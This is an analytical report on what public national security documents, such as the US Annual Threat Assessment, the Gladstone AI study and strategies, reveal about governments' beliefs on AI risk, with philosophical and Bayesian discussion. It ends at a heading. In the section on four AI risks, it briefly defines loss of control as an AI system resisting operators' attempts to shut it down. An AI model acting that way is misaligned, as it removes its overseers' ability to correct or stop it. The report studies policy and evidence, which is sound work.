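# What public national security documents show about governments' beliefs on AI risk

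## The public documents and how they are written

Governments tell the public a good deal about what they consider dangerous through security strategies, threat assessments, national risk registers, joint warnings from their agencies and speeches by the heads of their intelligence services. In this report, a public document is any official text on national security that a government releases to everyone. Many of these texts now have a passage on artificial intelligence, which researchers, journalists, companies and other governments read for signs of what the issuing government thinks AI could do.

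Two sentences in a new strategy on the need to keep humans in control of AI could mean that the government fears losing control of such systems. They could also be there because a drafter had a heading to fill, or because a ministry asked for them and nobody else cared enough to object. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing who wrote the sentences, who could have removed them, who had to receive them, and how far ahead the writers were looking.

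Several groups have reason to care what governments believe about AI risk. Policy forecasters care because a government that expects a rival to pull ahead will tend to fund chips and data centres, while one that expects to lose control of its own systems has a reason to restrain the companies that build them. People who have spent years warning ministers about AI want to know whether anyone listened. Outsiders could check this for pandemics afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists (2020) went back to testimony from early 2019, in which the US intelligence director told Congress that the world remained vulnerable to the next large outbreak. Senator Mark Warner defended open hearings to TIME on the same grounds, arguing that they let Americans "judge for themselves how our leaders are responding". Diplomats need an idea of what the other side worries about before they propose anything,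 and they do read these texts. After the US agencies wrote in March 2026 that China had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, a Chinese government spokeswoman had to answer questions about it in Beijing, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

### Seven kinds of document

The table shows the usual pattern, based on American practice for the first three kinds of document and the memorandum, and on British practice for the risk register.

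| Kind | Who drafts and who clears | Who receives it | Period | Does a law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security strategy | White House staff draft, the President approves | Congress | Open-ended, in practice a presidential term | Yes, every year |
| National defence strategy | Pentagon staff draft, the Secretary of Defense approves | Military leaders and the defence committees of Congress | Four years, with investments over five | Yes, every four years |
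| Threat assessment | Intelligence analysts draft, the agencies and their director clear | Intelligence and armed services committees of Congress | Mainly the next year | Yes, every year |
| Risk register | The Cabinet Office drafts with other departments, ministers approve | The public, businesses and emergency planners | A few years | No law requires publication |
| Presidential memorandum | National Security Council staff draft with departments, the President signs | The department heads to whom it gives orders | Until a president replaces it | No |
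| Joint agency statement | One or two lead agencies draft, every signatory clears | Companies and operators of computer systems | Rarely stated | No |
| Intelligence chief's speech | The chief's own staff draft, with varying outside review | An invited audience and the press | The past year and the near future | No |

American strategy-making rests partly on statutes and partly on the executive's own instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Strategy* says that strategy-making activities both guide spending and "convey intent to internal and external audiences". Both purposes therefore apply to the documents that the law requires as well as to the others.

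The U.S. Code requires the President to send Congress a national security strategy each year on the day of the budget, and a new President to send one within 150 days of taking office. Presidents have treated these deadlines loosely, and Donald Trump's second administration published its strategy in late 2025, months after the 150 days had run out. Since December 2019 the law has required a classified strategy, with an unclassified summary only if the President wants one; the earlier wording asked for both. Presidents since Ronald Reagan in 1987 have published strategies, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2015 National Security Strategy* (2017), they have tended to list broad priorities without ranking them. A paragraph on AI in such a text is therefore decent evidence that the White House wanted AI on the list, but poor evidence of how AI compares with the other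 entries.

Congress asks for more from the Pentagon than from the President. The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Defense* section, as it stood in December 2024, requires the Secretary to set out the most critical threats, how the department will choose among them, and the major investments of the next five years. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, gives advice. The Secretary must deliver both a classified and an unclassified version, and the unclassified version must be more than a summary of the classified one. If the Secretary follows these instructions, a sentence on AI in the Pentagon's strategy is more closely tied to spending than one in the President's.

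The other kinds of document have looser rules. In a risk register, officials score each risk for likelihood and impact, usually by imagining a bad but plausible event. This works well for floods and power cuts but badly for slow changes or dangers with no precedent, which include some of what people fear from AI. A presidential memorandum, such as the one Joe Biden signed on AI and national security in October 2024, gives named departments tasks and deadlines, so it is meant to be acted on. Every signatory to a joint statement can block a phrase, so the final text contains only wording that all of them could accept. The head of an intelligence service has more freedom in a speech, since fewer people need to agree to it.

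Documents from the same government can also differ in quality and message. Outside analysts writing in The National Interest (2026) called the intelligence agencies' 2026 assessment "sharper and more strategically sound" than the analysis in the administration's security and defence strategies.

### The Annual Threat Assessment from start to finish

The US Annual Threat Assessment is the US intelligence agencies' yearly report to Congress. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies, publishes an unclassified version. It is the best document to trace from drafting to publication because so much of that process is on the record.

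For a long time, only custom kept the annual public threat testimony going. Agency leaders had testified every year for a quarter of a century before the custom broke down in 2020 (Patja, Priess and colleagues, *Clapper, Hayden, and McCabe on the Worldwide Threat Briefing*, 2020). The 2019 testimony had angered President Trump. The following January, officials quietly asked the committees not to hold public hearings, according to a single source in CNN's *Intelligence officials ask Congress not to hold threats hearings after angering Trump* (2020). No hearing took place, and the Federation of American Scientists found that the written statement for 2020 remained classified.

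That December, Congress made the custom a legal requirement. It appears in the U.S. Code's *National intelligence strategy* pages, under the heading "Annual reports on worldwide threats". By the first Monday in February each year, the Director, in coordination with the heads of the agencies, must send an assessment of worldwide threats to the intelligence and armed services committees of both chambers. The report must be unclassified, and may include a classified annex (a secret section) only to protect intelligence sources and methods. If the committees ask, the Director must testify in open session, and a closed session may follow immediately.

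Congress requires the agencies to publish a report every year, so a new edition does not by itself show that their views have changed. But this provision names no topics, so when the agencies write about AI, someone in the process has chosen to.

The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts in the Director's office, does the drafting. *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)*, an older Congressional Research Service report, put its size at about 18 members and noted that the Director appoints them. Each of its national intelligence officers covers a region or a subject. Outsiders seldom learn who wrote a particular passage, but the question came up publicly in 2026 during a dispute over the Taiwan passage. Former officials told The Washington Times that the national intelligence officer for China had drafted it. A senior official replied that the judgements did not belong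 to any single analyst or to the Director.

In the foreword to the 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) states that the council worked with all the agencies and "the wider U.S. Government". The previous year's foreword, reprinted by Small Wars Journal (2025), also listed "foreign and external partners and experts". The omission may reflect narrower consultation or just an edit for brevity. Narrower consultation would matter for AI because much of the expertise is in companies and universities.

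People disagree about how much political leaders shape the assessment. Sydney Seiler's *The 2024 IC Annual Threat Assessment* (2024), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes the council's work as unpoliticised and open about dissent. An online defender of the China analyst, whom The Washington Times did not name, said that top officials largely drive the process. The 2026 text gives some support to the second view, at least on framing. Its foreword credits President Trump with "sealing" the Mexican border, and in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), the Director, Tulsi Gabbard, told a House committee that the assessment follows the order of priorities in the President's strategy. The pages on AI come after those on drugs, migration, terrorism, missiles and the Arctic. Because the order of topics follows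 the White House's priorities, AI's position in the report is weak evidence of how dangerous the analysts think it is.

The agencies write that they focus on the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year", along with some that early attention may keep from getting worse. They look further ahead when they have a projection. For example, they expect the number of missiles that threaten the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Still, a danger that analysts expected only in the 2030s would not necessarily appear in the report, no matter how serious they thought it was.

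Agency leaders have long been torn over what to release, as World Politics Review's *Making the Most of the Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2016) noted, though it also said that the yearly exercise forces the bureaucracy to clarify its thinking. Emily Harding and Jake Harrington, in CSIS's *Lessons from The Intelligence Community’s Annual Threat Assessment* (2022), pointed to the incentive to give almost everything "at least a passing reference", in case someone later accuses the agencies of missing it. A single line on some AI danger may be there only to guard against that accusation. The public text also rarely surprises specialists. ASIS International's *New Report Highlights U.S. Intelligence Agencies’ Threat Outlook* (2024) found no new information in the 41 pages of the 2024 edition or in the two-hour hearing.

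Robert Ashley, who directed the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2017 to 2020, described how he prepared for the worldwide threats hearing in The Cipher Brief's *A Worldwide Threats Hearing Guide from the Bleachers*. Work began six to eight weeks ahead. His analysts guessed the likely questions and briefed him on the regions and then on technical subjects, including "disruptive technology", in sessions of about two hours. Practice panels and a mock hearing followed. He studied from two books of about 200 pages each, one classified and one unclassified. Staff prepared a classified and an unclassified answer to each expected question so that he would rarely have to refuse to answer in public. He said he never felt pressure to soften his agency's view when he testified in 2018 and 2019. This is somewhat more credible because he had retired when he said it, but his account covers only one agency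 and ends just before the year in which the hearing was not held.

Officials' testimony can differ from their written reports. The agencies stopped updating the 2022 edition on 21 January, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, so at the hearings the report put China first while the witnesses talked mostly about the war. The report was more current in 2026, when the agencies used information up to 14 March and released it on 18 March, six weeks after the legal deadline.

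Even so, the spoken versions shifted within a day. In the Senate remarks that her office published with ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), Gabbard stated that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its uranium enrichment since the American strikes of 2025. On 19 March she told the House that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and still intended to rebuild. A smaller change concerned AI. The Senate text includes the phrase "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", probably with a "not" missing, and the phrase was gone by the House hearing. It therefore matters whether a quotation from "the assessment" comes from the written report, the prepared remarks or the remarks as delivered.

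### Four AI risks to keep apart

Officials use "AI risk" for several different dangers, and a reader who runs them together will find more concern, or less, than is there.

The first is misuse, where people use AI to do harm intentionally. The usual examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to ASIS International, the 2024 assessment covered the creation of new biochemical weapons, faked videos and political interference. In 2026, Gabbard cited an August 2025 data-extortion campaign in which the attackers used an AI tool. Official attention to a given misuse can also lapse. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the report no longer included disinformation that year.

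Another danger is that a rival develops better AI, even if the technology works exactly as its makers intend. The US agencies, for example, judge that China aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030.

AI failures in military use are errors. For example, a targeting system mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, or a commander trusts a recommendation based on bad data. Nobody intended the harm, the system was performing its assigned task, and people can withdraw the system from use.

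Loss of control means an AI system acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it, in a way they cannot readily stop. An example is a system that resists its operators' attempts to shut it down. A drone that hits the wrong building and then returns to base is a military failure rather than a loss of control, because its operators can still control it.

Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories, as when a criminal releases an AI program that he then cannot stop. The word "autonomy" is also ambiguous. It may refer to a drone that steers itself or to software that escapes supervision, and the 2026 assessment mentions "risk of AI autonomy" just after a passage on weapons and intelligence analysis. The distinctions matter because the fears call for different responses. A government that fears a rival has reason to build faster, while one that fears losing control seems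 to have reason to build more slowly. A government can hold both fears at once, but a page about China's ambitions does not show that the government fears losing control of AI.

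## What it means for a government to believe something

A journalist who writes that Washington believes AI could escape human control might mean any of four things. Intelligence analysts may have concluded this from the evidence. The president and a few advisers may personally believe it. The government may have made it the official position, which officials repeat in public whether or not they agree with it. Or civil servants may be using it as a working assumption, by writing contracts and emergency plans that make sense only if it is true.

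All four can differ at once. For example, a government might be considering whether an AI system could escape its operators' control in the next ten years. Its analysts might put the chance at one in ten, while the prime minister privately thinks it close to certain. The government's agreed line at a summit might be that experts disagree and more research would help. The officials who buy software for the power grid might assume that somebody can always switch it off, and have no plans for a day when nobody can. Foreign diplomats who read the summit statement would learn only the official position.

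Edouard and Jeremie Harris, brothers who run a small firm called Gladstone AI, began briefing American officials on AI risk in 2021. They told TIME that many officials at their early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said that dealing with them was a job for another team or department. If that account is right, many people in the government believed that AI posed significant risks, but hardly anyone acted on that belief.

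Public documents provide evidence of all four, though unevenly. The Annual Threat Assessment comes closest to the analysts' judgement, in the form the agencies have cleared. A security strategy gives the official position. Budgets and presidential memoranda full of deadlines provide some evidence of the working assumption. Leaders' convictions mostly come out in interviews, memoirs and leaks.

### Adding up the members

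Philosophers have argued for decades over what it means for a group to believe something. In 1975, Anthony Quinton called talk of group beliefs "plainly metaphorical", an indirect way of describing what the group's members think. List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, calls group beliefs in this sense aggregate attitudes, because an observer arrives at them by summarising individual attitudes. In the simplest version, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, a group believes a claim if and only if all or most of its members do.

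It is hard to define a government's beliefs by its members' beliefs because it is unclear which members count. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, compares two sentences about Russia. We take the claim that Russia believed in 1916 that Rasputin was evil to be about most Russians, but we take the claim that Russia expected milder German demands at the Brest-Litovsk peace talks of 1917 to be about a handful of negotiators. The US government employs about two million civilians, most of whom have presumably never formed a view on whether AI systems might resist being shut down. Counting all of them would be uninformative, so whether the government believes this depends on which few people we count.

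We also have to decide how many members of a group must believe something before we say the group believes it. Pettigrew thinks this depends on what the listener will do with the answer. If 70% of the scientists on a climate panel accept a forecast, he would tell a curious historian that the panel believes it, but he might want a larger share before saying the same to a minister who is about to rely on it. It also matters whether the remaining 30% think the forecast is false or have no opinion. This distinction is important for AI, because many officials who don't share a worry about loss of control may never have looked into it.

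Counting how many people hold a view works tolerably well for identifying the analysts' judgement, since analysts are few and their job is to reach one, but it works badly for texts that no individual fully believes. Pettigrew gives the example of a hiring committee with three members and four candidates. All three members rank Caleb third, but they agree to present him as the best candidate because he is the only one nobody ranked last. Joint communiqués probably often involve similar compromises.

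### Joint commitment

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert built her account of collective belief around groups like this committee. In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), she proposed the joint acceptance model. As Pettigrew states it, a group believes a claim when its members have each openly expressed their willingness to accept it jointly with the others, and all of them know this about one another. In later work, Gilbert described the members as jointly committed to believing the claim "as a body", which doesn't require any of them to believe it personally.

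Gilbert's model explains why colleagues get angry when someone departs from the agreed line, which we can't explain just by counting how many of them believe it. In *Remarks on collective belief* (1994), she argued that a joint commitment obliges members not to speak in certain ways, so it is appropriate to rebuke a member who does. Similarly, a diplomat who publicly contradicts her ministry's position on AI can expect a reprimand, even from colleagues who privately agree with her. In the 2026 dispute over the Taiwan passage in the Annual Threat Assessment, a senior official insisted that the judgements belonged to no single analyst, which is how people talk about a joint commitment.

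Critics doubt that this is belief at all. Some point out that a committee can choose what to accept, whereas people can't simply choose their beliefs. Gilbert replies that philosophers think so only because they take individuals as their model. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015) traces part of the doubt to her wording, since a commitment to "doing something as a body" sounds more like an agreement to act than a state of mind. Jennifer Lackey's objection, which Pettigrew discusses, is harder to answer. Suppose a tobacco company's executives and chief scientists all know that cigarette smoke causes cancer, and agree to adopt the opposite as the company's view so that the company can honestly deny the danger. On Gilbert's definition, the company now believes that smoke is harmless, so it isn't lying when it says so. Lackey thinks this refutes the definition. Pettigrew allows that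 in a sense the company believes it, but holds that it would still be liable, because it set up its procedures to avoid learning the truth.

A defence ministry could do the same with an AI system it had already sold to an ally. So whatever philosophers decide to call it, Gilbert's joint commitment describes the official position well but is a poor guide to the analysts' judgement. Public documents are excellent evidence of a joint commitment because it consists mostly of the members' open agreement. For the same reason, it is of limited use to a forecaster, who wants to know what the officials would say to each other in private.

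### Group agents and the three agencies

For Christian List and Philip Pettit, a group agent is a set of people organised so that the group has beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on them. Its beliefs are the internal states that guide its actions, as a person's beliefs guide theirs. List counts courts, companies and especially states as group agents, and he notes that a state may act, through its intelligence services, on claims that most citizens have never considered. This account is close to the working assumption.

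List and Pettit argue that a group's beliefs cannot just be the sum of its members' beliefs. Their argument rests on a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose that three agencies each send an official to draft a five-year national AI strategy. The officials have to decide whether a sufficiently advanced AI system could escape its operators' control, and whether systems that advanced could arrive within those five years. All three agree that the government should prepare now if and only if both answers are yes.

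| | Could escape control | Could arrive in the planning period | Prepare now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agency B | Yes | No | No |
| Agency C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Agency B's official thinks such systems are decades away. Agency C's official expects them soon but trusts engineers to control them. Each of the three officials holds consistent views, but the views held by a majority contradict one another.

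What the public reads depends on how the officials draft the strategy. If they vote on one sentence at a time, they will warn that AI systems could escape control and that such systems could arrive within five years, but propose nothing. An outsider might wrongly conclude that the warning was for show or that the real plans were in a classified annex. If the officials vote only on what to do, preparation loses two to one, and the strategy may not mention the danger even though each premise has majority support. They could also restore consistency as List suggests, by accepting the majority view on the two questions of fact and deriving the recommendation from it. The strategy would then call for preparations that two of the three agencies oppose and might put little effort into.

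If every agency must approve every sentence, neither warning can be included, because each has one official who rejects it. All three officials can still sign a statement that the government should prepare if advanced AI could escape control and could arrive within the period. That is the most they can honestly say together, given their disagreement about the facts, though to an outsider it would look like boilerplate.

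List reports that, except in special cases, no way of combining members' views can guarantee that a group's positions on connected questions are complete and consistent if its position on each question depends only on what members think about that question. So even a researcher who knew every official's opinion on loss of control could not work out the strategy's sentence on it. She would also need to know their opinions on related questions and the drafting rule.

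Deriving the conclusion from the premises can also give odd results. Pettigrew imagines 100 testers who watch a batch of pencil sharpeners go through 100 safety tests. Each tester doubts the result of a different test, so nobody believes the batch is safe, but 99 of the 100 accept the result of any given test. Pettigrew concludes that the group believes the batch is safe, which seems fine for pencil sharpeners. If a panel certified an AI system for use in a nuclear warning centre in the same way, I suspect few people would want to rely on the certificate.

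List argues that we can credit a group with beliefs only if its behaviour is reasonably consistent, and that the burden of proof is on whoever claims that the group is an agent. Isolated lapses don't matter, since individuals have them too. But if one ministry warns of uncontrollable AI while another buys systems with no means of shutting them down, and nobody in the government notices or minds, the government may have no belief on that subject.

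### Bargaining between offices

*Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis by the American political scientist Graham Allison, presents three models of government decisions. In one, policy results from bargaining between officials who have different jobs, interests and amounts of power, and the outcome may be something none of them intended. Agencies rarely vote on a text, so bargaining is a more realistic picture of how they settle one.

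In the example of the three agencies, Agency A's official might win a paragraph on loss of control by giving up a budget line for it. Agency B's official might let the paragraph through because she needs A's support on shipbuilding. The published paragraph then shows that one office cared about the subject and that the others had no strong reason to oppose it, but it doesn't show a shared conviction. Agency A's official may also have given up the money needed to act on it.

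### Three hard cases

In March 2024, many news reports repeated a warning that AI could "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species". The warning came from a study that the US State Department had commissioned from Gladstone AI. In that study, *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) warned that people could turn advanced AI into a weapon and that its developers could lose control of it. They called for a new agency with the power to license AI development. They state on the first page that their views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State" or of the government. Egan reported in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that a department official told CNN the same thing.

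The disclaimer establishes the official position, but it is weak evidence of what anyone at the department thought, because departments routinely require such wording from contractors. The contract's history is better evidence. TIME traced the contract to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams deal with chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The bureau invited bids in October 2022 for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. ChatGPT came out the following month, so the bureau was not reacting to the publicity around it. The price was $250,000, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). This history is good evidence that one team thought the question worth asking, though a decision to add AI to those risks would have been much better evidence that the bureau had reached an answer.

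The contents are even weaker evidence of what the government believes. The authors spoke to more than 200 people, many of them outside the government, and they cite documents from OpenAI and Anthropic for the claim that AI companies take loss of control seriously. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris described workshops at which weapons experts from across the government criticised the analysis and recommendations. That shows that the experts heard the argument, but not that they accepted it, and Harris had an interest in making them sound receptive. The White House spokeswoman whom Egan quoted neither endorsed nor disputed the findings, and instead pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI.

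A congressional commission has firmer official standing and can mislead readers more. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has twelve members, chosen by the leaders of both parties in Congress. In November 2024, it recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. Gilbert's account fits the commissioners well, since they openly adopted the recommendation together. But they run no department, and neither Congress nor the President has to follow their advice. The recommendation is also about beating a rival, so it is almost no evidence of whether anyone feared losing control of AI. Readers abroad who took it for an American decision to race would have mistaken the advice of twelve appointees for the position of a government. Assessments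 required by law, such as the one on catastrophic risks that RAND researchers wrote, raise a similar problem.

Former officials can speak more freely. Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, gave an interview to Ezra Klein of The New York Times in 2025, part of which appears in an online discussion titled *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*. Buchanan said his team had been building a foundation for something that would not arrive during its time in office. Klein objected that the administration's response didn't match its belief, since nearly everything it had asked of AI companies was voluntary. Buchanan replied that one can consistently expect a transformative technology soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He singled out chip export controls as a step worth taking early.

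His testimony is good evidence of what some senior advisers believed. He was there, and he no longer had to clear his words with colleagues, although former officials still have to protect secrets. His claim that his team saw the technology coming flatters him and should be discounted somewhat, but his admission that it had no detailed plan is easier to believe. His account is weak evidence of what other parts of the government, or the administration that had replaced his, believed. The passage quoted in the discussion is about national security and economic strength, so it should not be read as testimony about loss of control.

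The lack of drastic action is weak evidence for the harsher conclusion that one participant in the discussion drew from it, that "the government hasn't a clue." Officials who are convinced of a danger may lack legal powers, votes in Congress, or any measure they expect to work. Klein's complaint does show that the advisers' conviction had not become the working assumption of the government as a whole.

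### Is it only shorthand?

A sceptic can say that all of this only restates the obvious point that governments have no minds. Another participant in the same discussion thought "the government" was too large and incoherent to know anything much more complicated than a few headlines, although particular people and teams inside it might. Pettigrew reaches a similar practical conclusion for a different reason. He thinks that sentences about what groups believe do express something, but that listeners misunderstand them so often that speakers should avoid them wherever misunderstanding is likely. In his example, someone who says that Bangladesh thinks Russia's invasion of Ukraine is just may mean a few top officials, while the audience hears a claim about the whole population and starts to think worse of Bangladeshis.

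The sceptic is right about many headlines, including those that presented the Gladstone report as a warning from the American government. But the idea that governments have beliefs is still worth keeping, because some facts about governments are not facts about any official's opinions. An export control on chips binds staff who have never heard the reasons for it, and it still applies after the officials who wrote it have left. Pettigrew describes a university whose pay and promotion rules are best explained by the belief that women's work is worth less, although nobody there believes it. A government could likewise run its power grid as if AI systems will always obey, even if no employee would defend that claim. Asking only about individual opinions would miss this belief, which might be the most dangerous one the government had.

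The different senses of government belief also change at different speeds. When Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, he revoked the executive order that the White House spokeswoman had cited ten months earlier. The official position changed that day, but most of the government analysts who had been studying AI presumably held the same opinions the next morning, since the technology had not changed.

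## How much a sentence, or its absence, should change an estimate

Based on interviews and past speeches, a forecaster estimates a 30% chance that the leaders of an intelligence agency think loss of control over AI is a serious risk. The agency then publishes its yearly report, which includes a sentence about keeping humans in control of AI. To revise her estimate, she has to estimate how probable that sentence would be if the leaders held the belief and how probable it would be if they did not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.

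The rule for using the ratio is a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Suppose these are the forecaster's prior odds, meaning her odds before she read the sentence, that leaders think the risk is serious. Suppose also that leaders who thought so would get such a sentence into the report 60% of the time, and that it would appear 30% of the time even if they didn't, because a drafter thought a page on AI should have one. The ratio of 60% to 30% is 2, so her posterior odds, meaning her odds after reading the sentence, should be double her prior odds. That makes them 0.86, which is a probability of about 46%.

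The sentence should raise her estimate, but she should still think it slightly more likely than not that the leaders don't hold the belief. How alarming the sentence sounds doesn't matter in itself. If the agency would have published it whatever its leaders thought, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her estimate shouldn't change. Her starting point also matters, since a colleague who began at 5% would end at about 10% after reading the same sentence. She can multiply the ratios of several sentences only if the sentences are independent, which they aren't if a drafter copied one from another.

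An estimate of how likely a document is to include a sentence also implies how likely it is to omit it. The table applies the same 30% to three imaginary documents.

| Document | Chance of a mention with the belief | Chance of a mention without it | 30% after a mention | 30% after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy with a general passage on AI | 60% | 30% | 46% | 20% |
| Report on named adversaries in the coming year | 20% | 5% | 63% | 27% |
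| List that must include every serious threat | 90% | 5% | 89% | 4% |

Leaders who thought the risk serious would still leave it out of the report on the coming year 80% of the time, because the subject mostly falls outside what the report covers. Leaders who didn't think it serious would leave it out 95% of the time. Silence is therefore 0.84 times as likely if they hold the belief as if they don't, which lowers a 30% estimate that they hold it to only about 27%. If the agency had to list every serious threat, leaders with the belief would leave this one out perhaps 10% of the time, and silence would lower the estimate to about 4%.

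A mention of loss of control in the one-year report would be so out of place that it should change an estimate more than the same mention in a strategy. The forecaster should put the chance of finding one below one in ten.

### When silence is evidence

Logic textbooks warn against the argument from ignorance, which treats the lack of evidence for a claim as a reason to reject it. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that some versions are legitimate and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. TASO, an English body that helps universities evaluate their programmes, gives an example from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel. If you feel in your pocket for change and find none, you have strong evidence that the pocket contains none.

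Public documents can rarely be searched as completely as a pocket. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan 2012) compares two well-known silences. In a Sherlock Holmes story, a dog does not bark on the night a racehorse disappears, and Holmes infers that the dog knew the visitor. The inference works because the dog was in the stable and would have barked at a stranger, and the boys sleeping in the loft would have heard it. The silence of Paul's letters on the details of Jesus's life is harder to interpret, because Paul was writing to congregations about their own affairs and may have had no reason to retell a story they already knew.

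A threat assessment's silence about a danger should change an estimate much only if the writers looked into the danger and it falls within what the document covers. They must also have had some reason to include it, such as a legal duty or fear of blame, and no stronger reason to leave it out, such as secrecy or the risk of displeasing a minister. The reader also needs the whole text, because whoever chose an excerpt may have left out the passage that mentions the danger.

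The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment meets these conditions only in part. It focuses on the coming year and on foreign enemies, but it also covers the threat to encryption from a type of quantum computer that no country has built, and the accidental release of pathogens, which needs no hostile intent. The U.S. Intelligence Community could therefore have included the risk of an AI system escaping its operators' control. This is a reason to put the chance that it would omit that risk, even if it believed in it, at 80% rather than nearer 95%.

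Other features of the 2026 edition make silence less informative. CSO Online's *ODNI to CISOs on threat assessments* (2026) described a shift away from the global, future-leaning assessment of earlier years. An opinion piece, OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment*, attributed omissions that critics had complained about to restraint. ThreatCluster's *2026 Intelligence Assessment Highlights Cyber Threats from Adversaries* noted that the agencies did not name Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, the hacking operations against American water supplies and telecommunications. The agencies undoubtedly believe these operations exist, and they did write that China was positioning itself in advance for cyberattacks. Someone who searched the text only for the names would have wrongly concluded that it omitted the danger.

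Documents with a longer horizon are a better place to look for long-range dangers. *Global Trends 2040* is part of a series that the National Intelligence Council has published every four years since 1997, and each edition covers about two decades. If the council thought that AI might escape human control in the 2030s, it would have had less excuse for leaving that out.

A duty to list threats doesn't always make a document more informative, either. Analysts who fear blame for an omission may list everything, as Harding and Harrington of CSIS suggested they do. If that makes a mention 60% likely even when the government doesn't hold the belief, a mention raises a 30% estimate only to 39%, and silence lowers it to about 10% instead of 4%.

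Secular Frontier's blog post *The Argument from Silence, Part 1* sets out the reasoning formally. If a source is silent, the hypothesis was not much more probable than its rival to begin with, and silence is more probable if the rival is true, then, other evidence being equal, the hypothesis is probably false. The forecaster's one-year report meets these conditions. But at 30% she already thought the hypothesis probably false, and the silence lowered her estimate by only three points. Had she started at 55%, the same silence would have left her just above 50%, and the conclusion wouldn't follow. The argument therefore also has to include how many times more probable silence is if the rival is true.

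Readers also can't tell from silence whether officials have examined a danger and dismissed it or have never examined it. Suppose the forecaster's remaining 70% consists of a 50% chance that the leaders have no view on loss of control and a 20% chance that they have concluded it is negligible. Leaders would be equally silent in either case. Silence in the one-year report then raises the chance of dismissal from 20% to about 21%. Even silence in the complete list raises it only to about 27%, because having no view becomes the most likely explanation, at about 68%.

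A missing reassurance can be evidence of what a government believes. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, a paper on why people take a failure to deny something as an admission, suggests that silence often reflects a conflict between what a source wants its audience to believe and constraints such as the need to be accurate. A source that has an obvious motive to make a claim but doesn't make it probably doesn't believe it. A government that wants its companies to lead in AI would presumably like to tell the public that operators can always switch the systems off. The AI pages of the 2026 assessment contain no such assurance, which is slight evidence that the agencies would not vouch for the claim, though perhaps nobody thought to include it.

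In September 2026 a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could cause human extinction, and the Pentagon rejected the warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Officials who privately shared the fear could have declined to comment, so an explicit denial from them would be less likely than silence. The denial establishes the department's official position, but it is weaker evidence of private beliefs, since a department that buys AI systems has reasons to play down their dangers.

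### Van Evera's four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera divided evidence into four kinds in 1997, and researchers who trace the causes of events still use his names for them. *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, a political science newsletter, describes the framework as drawing informally on Bayesian logic. Each kind corresponds to a different pair of probabilities.

In a **hoop test**, the evidence is almost certain to exist if the hypothesis is true, so its absence nearly rules the hypothesis out, while its presence adds little support. Suppose the hypothesis is that US agencies officially counted loss of control among their top concerns for the American homeland in the coming year. The 2026 assessment lists those concerns on its opening page about the homeland: organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, major power competition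 and weapons of mass destruction. AI is not on the list, and it almost certainly would be if the hypothesis were true, so we can reject the hypothesis. The list is much weaker evidence about whether analysts expect trouble from AI in ten years.

A **smoking gun** is evidence that would be very unlikely if the hypothesis were false, such as a recently fired gun in a suspect's hand. Its absence weakens the hypothesis without refuting it. Gabbard (2026), in her prepared testimony to the Senate, warned of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This is close to a smoking gun for the hypothesis that her official position was that the machines themselves are a danger, as well as the people who use them. A director who meant only misuse would have had little reason to put it that way. But the testimony is probably missing a "not" two sentences later,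 and an odd phrase is weaker evidence if the text was carelessly drafted.

Evidence is **doubly decisive** when it is very likely if the hypothesis is true and very unlikely if it is false. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, warns that such evidence is rare in practice. Public documents supply it mainly for modest claims about policy. In the October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to build a lasting capability to lead voluntary safety testing of advanced models before release. This instruction comes close to settling whether his White House wanted the government to do such testing, but not why.

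Most evidence about governments and AI is a **straw in the wind**, meaning it is somewhat more likely under one hypothesis than the other. One example is the State Department's contract with Gladstone AI for a study. A bureau that feared loss of control might well have paid for it, but so might one that wanted to find out whether the fear was reasonable.

A hoop test or smoking gun becomes a straw in the wind when there is real doubt about the probabilities behind it. The same sentence can also be a different kind of test for different hypotheses, so it is a mistake to call it a smoking gun without first stating the hypothesis.

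### Klippenstein's inference from three sentences

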